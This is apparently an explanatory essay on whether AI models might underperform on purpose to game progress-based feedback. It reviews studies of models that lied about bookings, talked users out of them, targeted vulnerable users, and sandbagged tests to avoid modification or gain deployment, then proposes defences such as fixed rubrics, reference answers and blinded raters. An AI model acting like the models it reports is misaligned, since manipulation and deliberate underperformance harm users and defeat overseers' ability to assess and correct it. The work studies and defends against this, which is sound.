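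When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them. For example, it might ask whether someone really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This resembles expectation management, because the model made the user easier to satisfy instead of doing the job better. But it happened within a conversation of at most two turns, and the model didn't deliberately perform badly to make its later work look good.

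In another task, the model learned to behave harmfully only towards vulnerable users, even when they made up just 2% of the population. It could identify them from background information the researchers had included about each user's character. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no such information about paid annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. That was a limit of the 2024 method, and better long-horizon training could remove it.

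Since then, researchers have paid more attention to *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics but told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar set-up. The instructions warn the model that high scores on dangerous skills will lead to further training, and they tell it to underperform covertly.

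Learners may vary in how convincingly they can underperform. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The test would also miss a learner that dropped from 8 to 4, since it could still score well above chance.

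In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which models those were. In this and the other sandbagging experiments, researchers supplied the reason to do badly through instructions or training. Some instructions told the model that doing badly would get it deployed or help it avoid modification, but none offered better ratings for its later work.

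None of these studies tests expectation management. A test would need a rater whose standard falls after poor work and a learner that can benefit from the lower standard later. Existing work shows that models can learn to influence feedback and can deliberately underperform when they have a reason to, but not that training on progress-based feedback would lead a model to underperform in order to influence feedback.

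### Making a bad start unprofitable

The most direct defence is to reward the level of performance instead of the change. Under a fixed rubric, a learner that stays at 8 for twenty attempts earns 160 points, while one that alternates between 4 and 8 earns 120. The rubric can still guide a beginner if it gives partial credit for intermediate steps. But raters have to apply it consistently, and their criteria can change as they see more answers.

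Reference answers help with this because raters can compare each new answer with a saved one. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models as their reference, but they suggest that saved pairs of prompts and answers would be stricter, since an unchanged model still receives new prompts. They also warn against removing every change in standards, because users' needs may have grown. Their solution is to report one score against the fixed standard and another against the current one.

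The reference shouldn't be the learner's own latest version. If raters compare each version with the previous one, without knowing which is which, their general standard cancels out, but using the margin between the two as the training signal still rewards progress. If the developer discards versions that lose, a bad version is not penalized and the next one gets full credit for recovering, as in the w = 0 case.

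Comparing each version with the best earlier one fixes that problem, because a return from 4 to 8 earns nothing if an earlier version already reached 8. The learner can still benefit from a weak first version, so the developer also needs a reference from outside the series. Blind comparisons across versions work well for finding the better version, but the developer has to be careful about turning the results into a reward.

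Developers can also keep raters from knowing the learner's history. *Rating the Pitch* recommends hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations alongside their ratings. Hiding the name may not be enough if people can recognise a model from its style. Blinding makes it harder for one learner to lower the standard it is held to, but it doesn't keep standards fixed. Arena voters became stricter without knowing which models they were judging.

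Rotating the raters would have a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues did the equivalent by moving their agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's sacrifice went to another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in their simple tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. With human raters, rotation would probably help less if every copy of a model behaved the same way, because the copies could all lower people's expectations together.

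Hiding the learner's history from raters who are judging unfinished work conflicts with Dandekar and colleagues' advice to tell raters about a learner's limits. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by hiding the history when raters judge finished answers and telling them about the learner's current ability when the outcome depends on what the learner does next.

Blinding isn't possible when an assistant works with the same person for months. The developer can instead ask other people to score samples of the assistant's work against fixed references and leave the user's sense of improvement out of the training reward.
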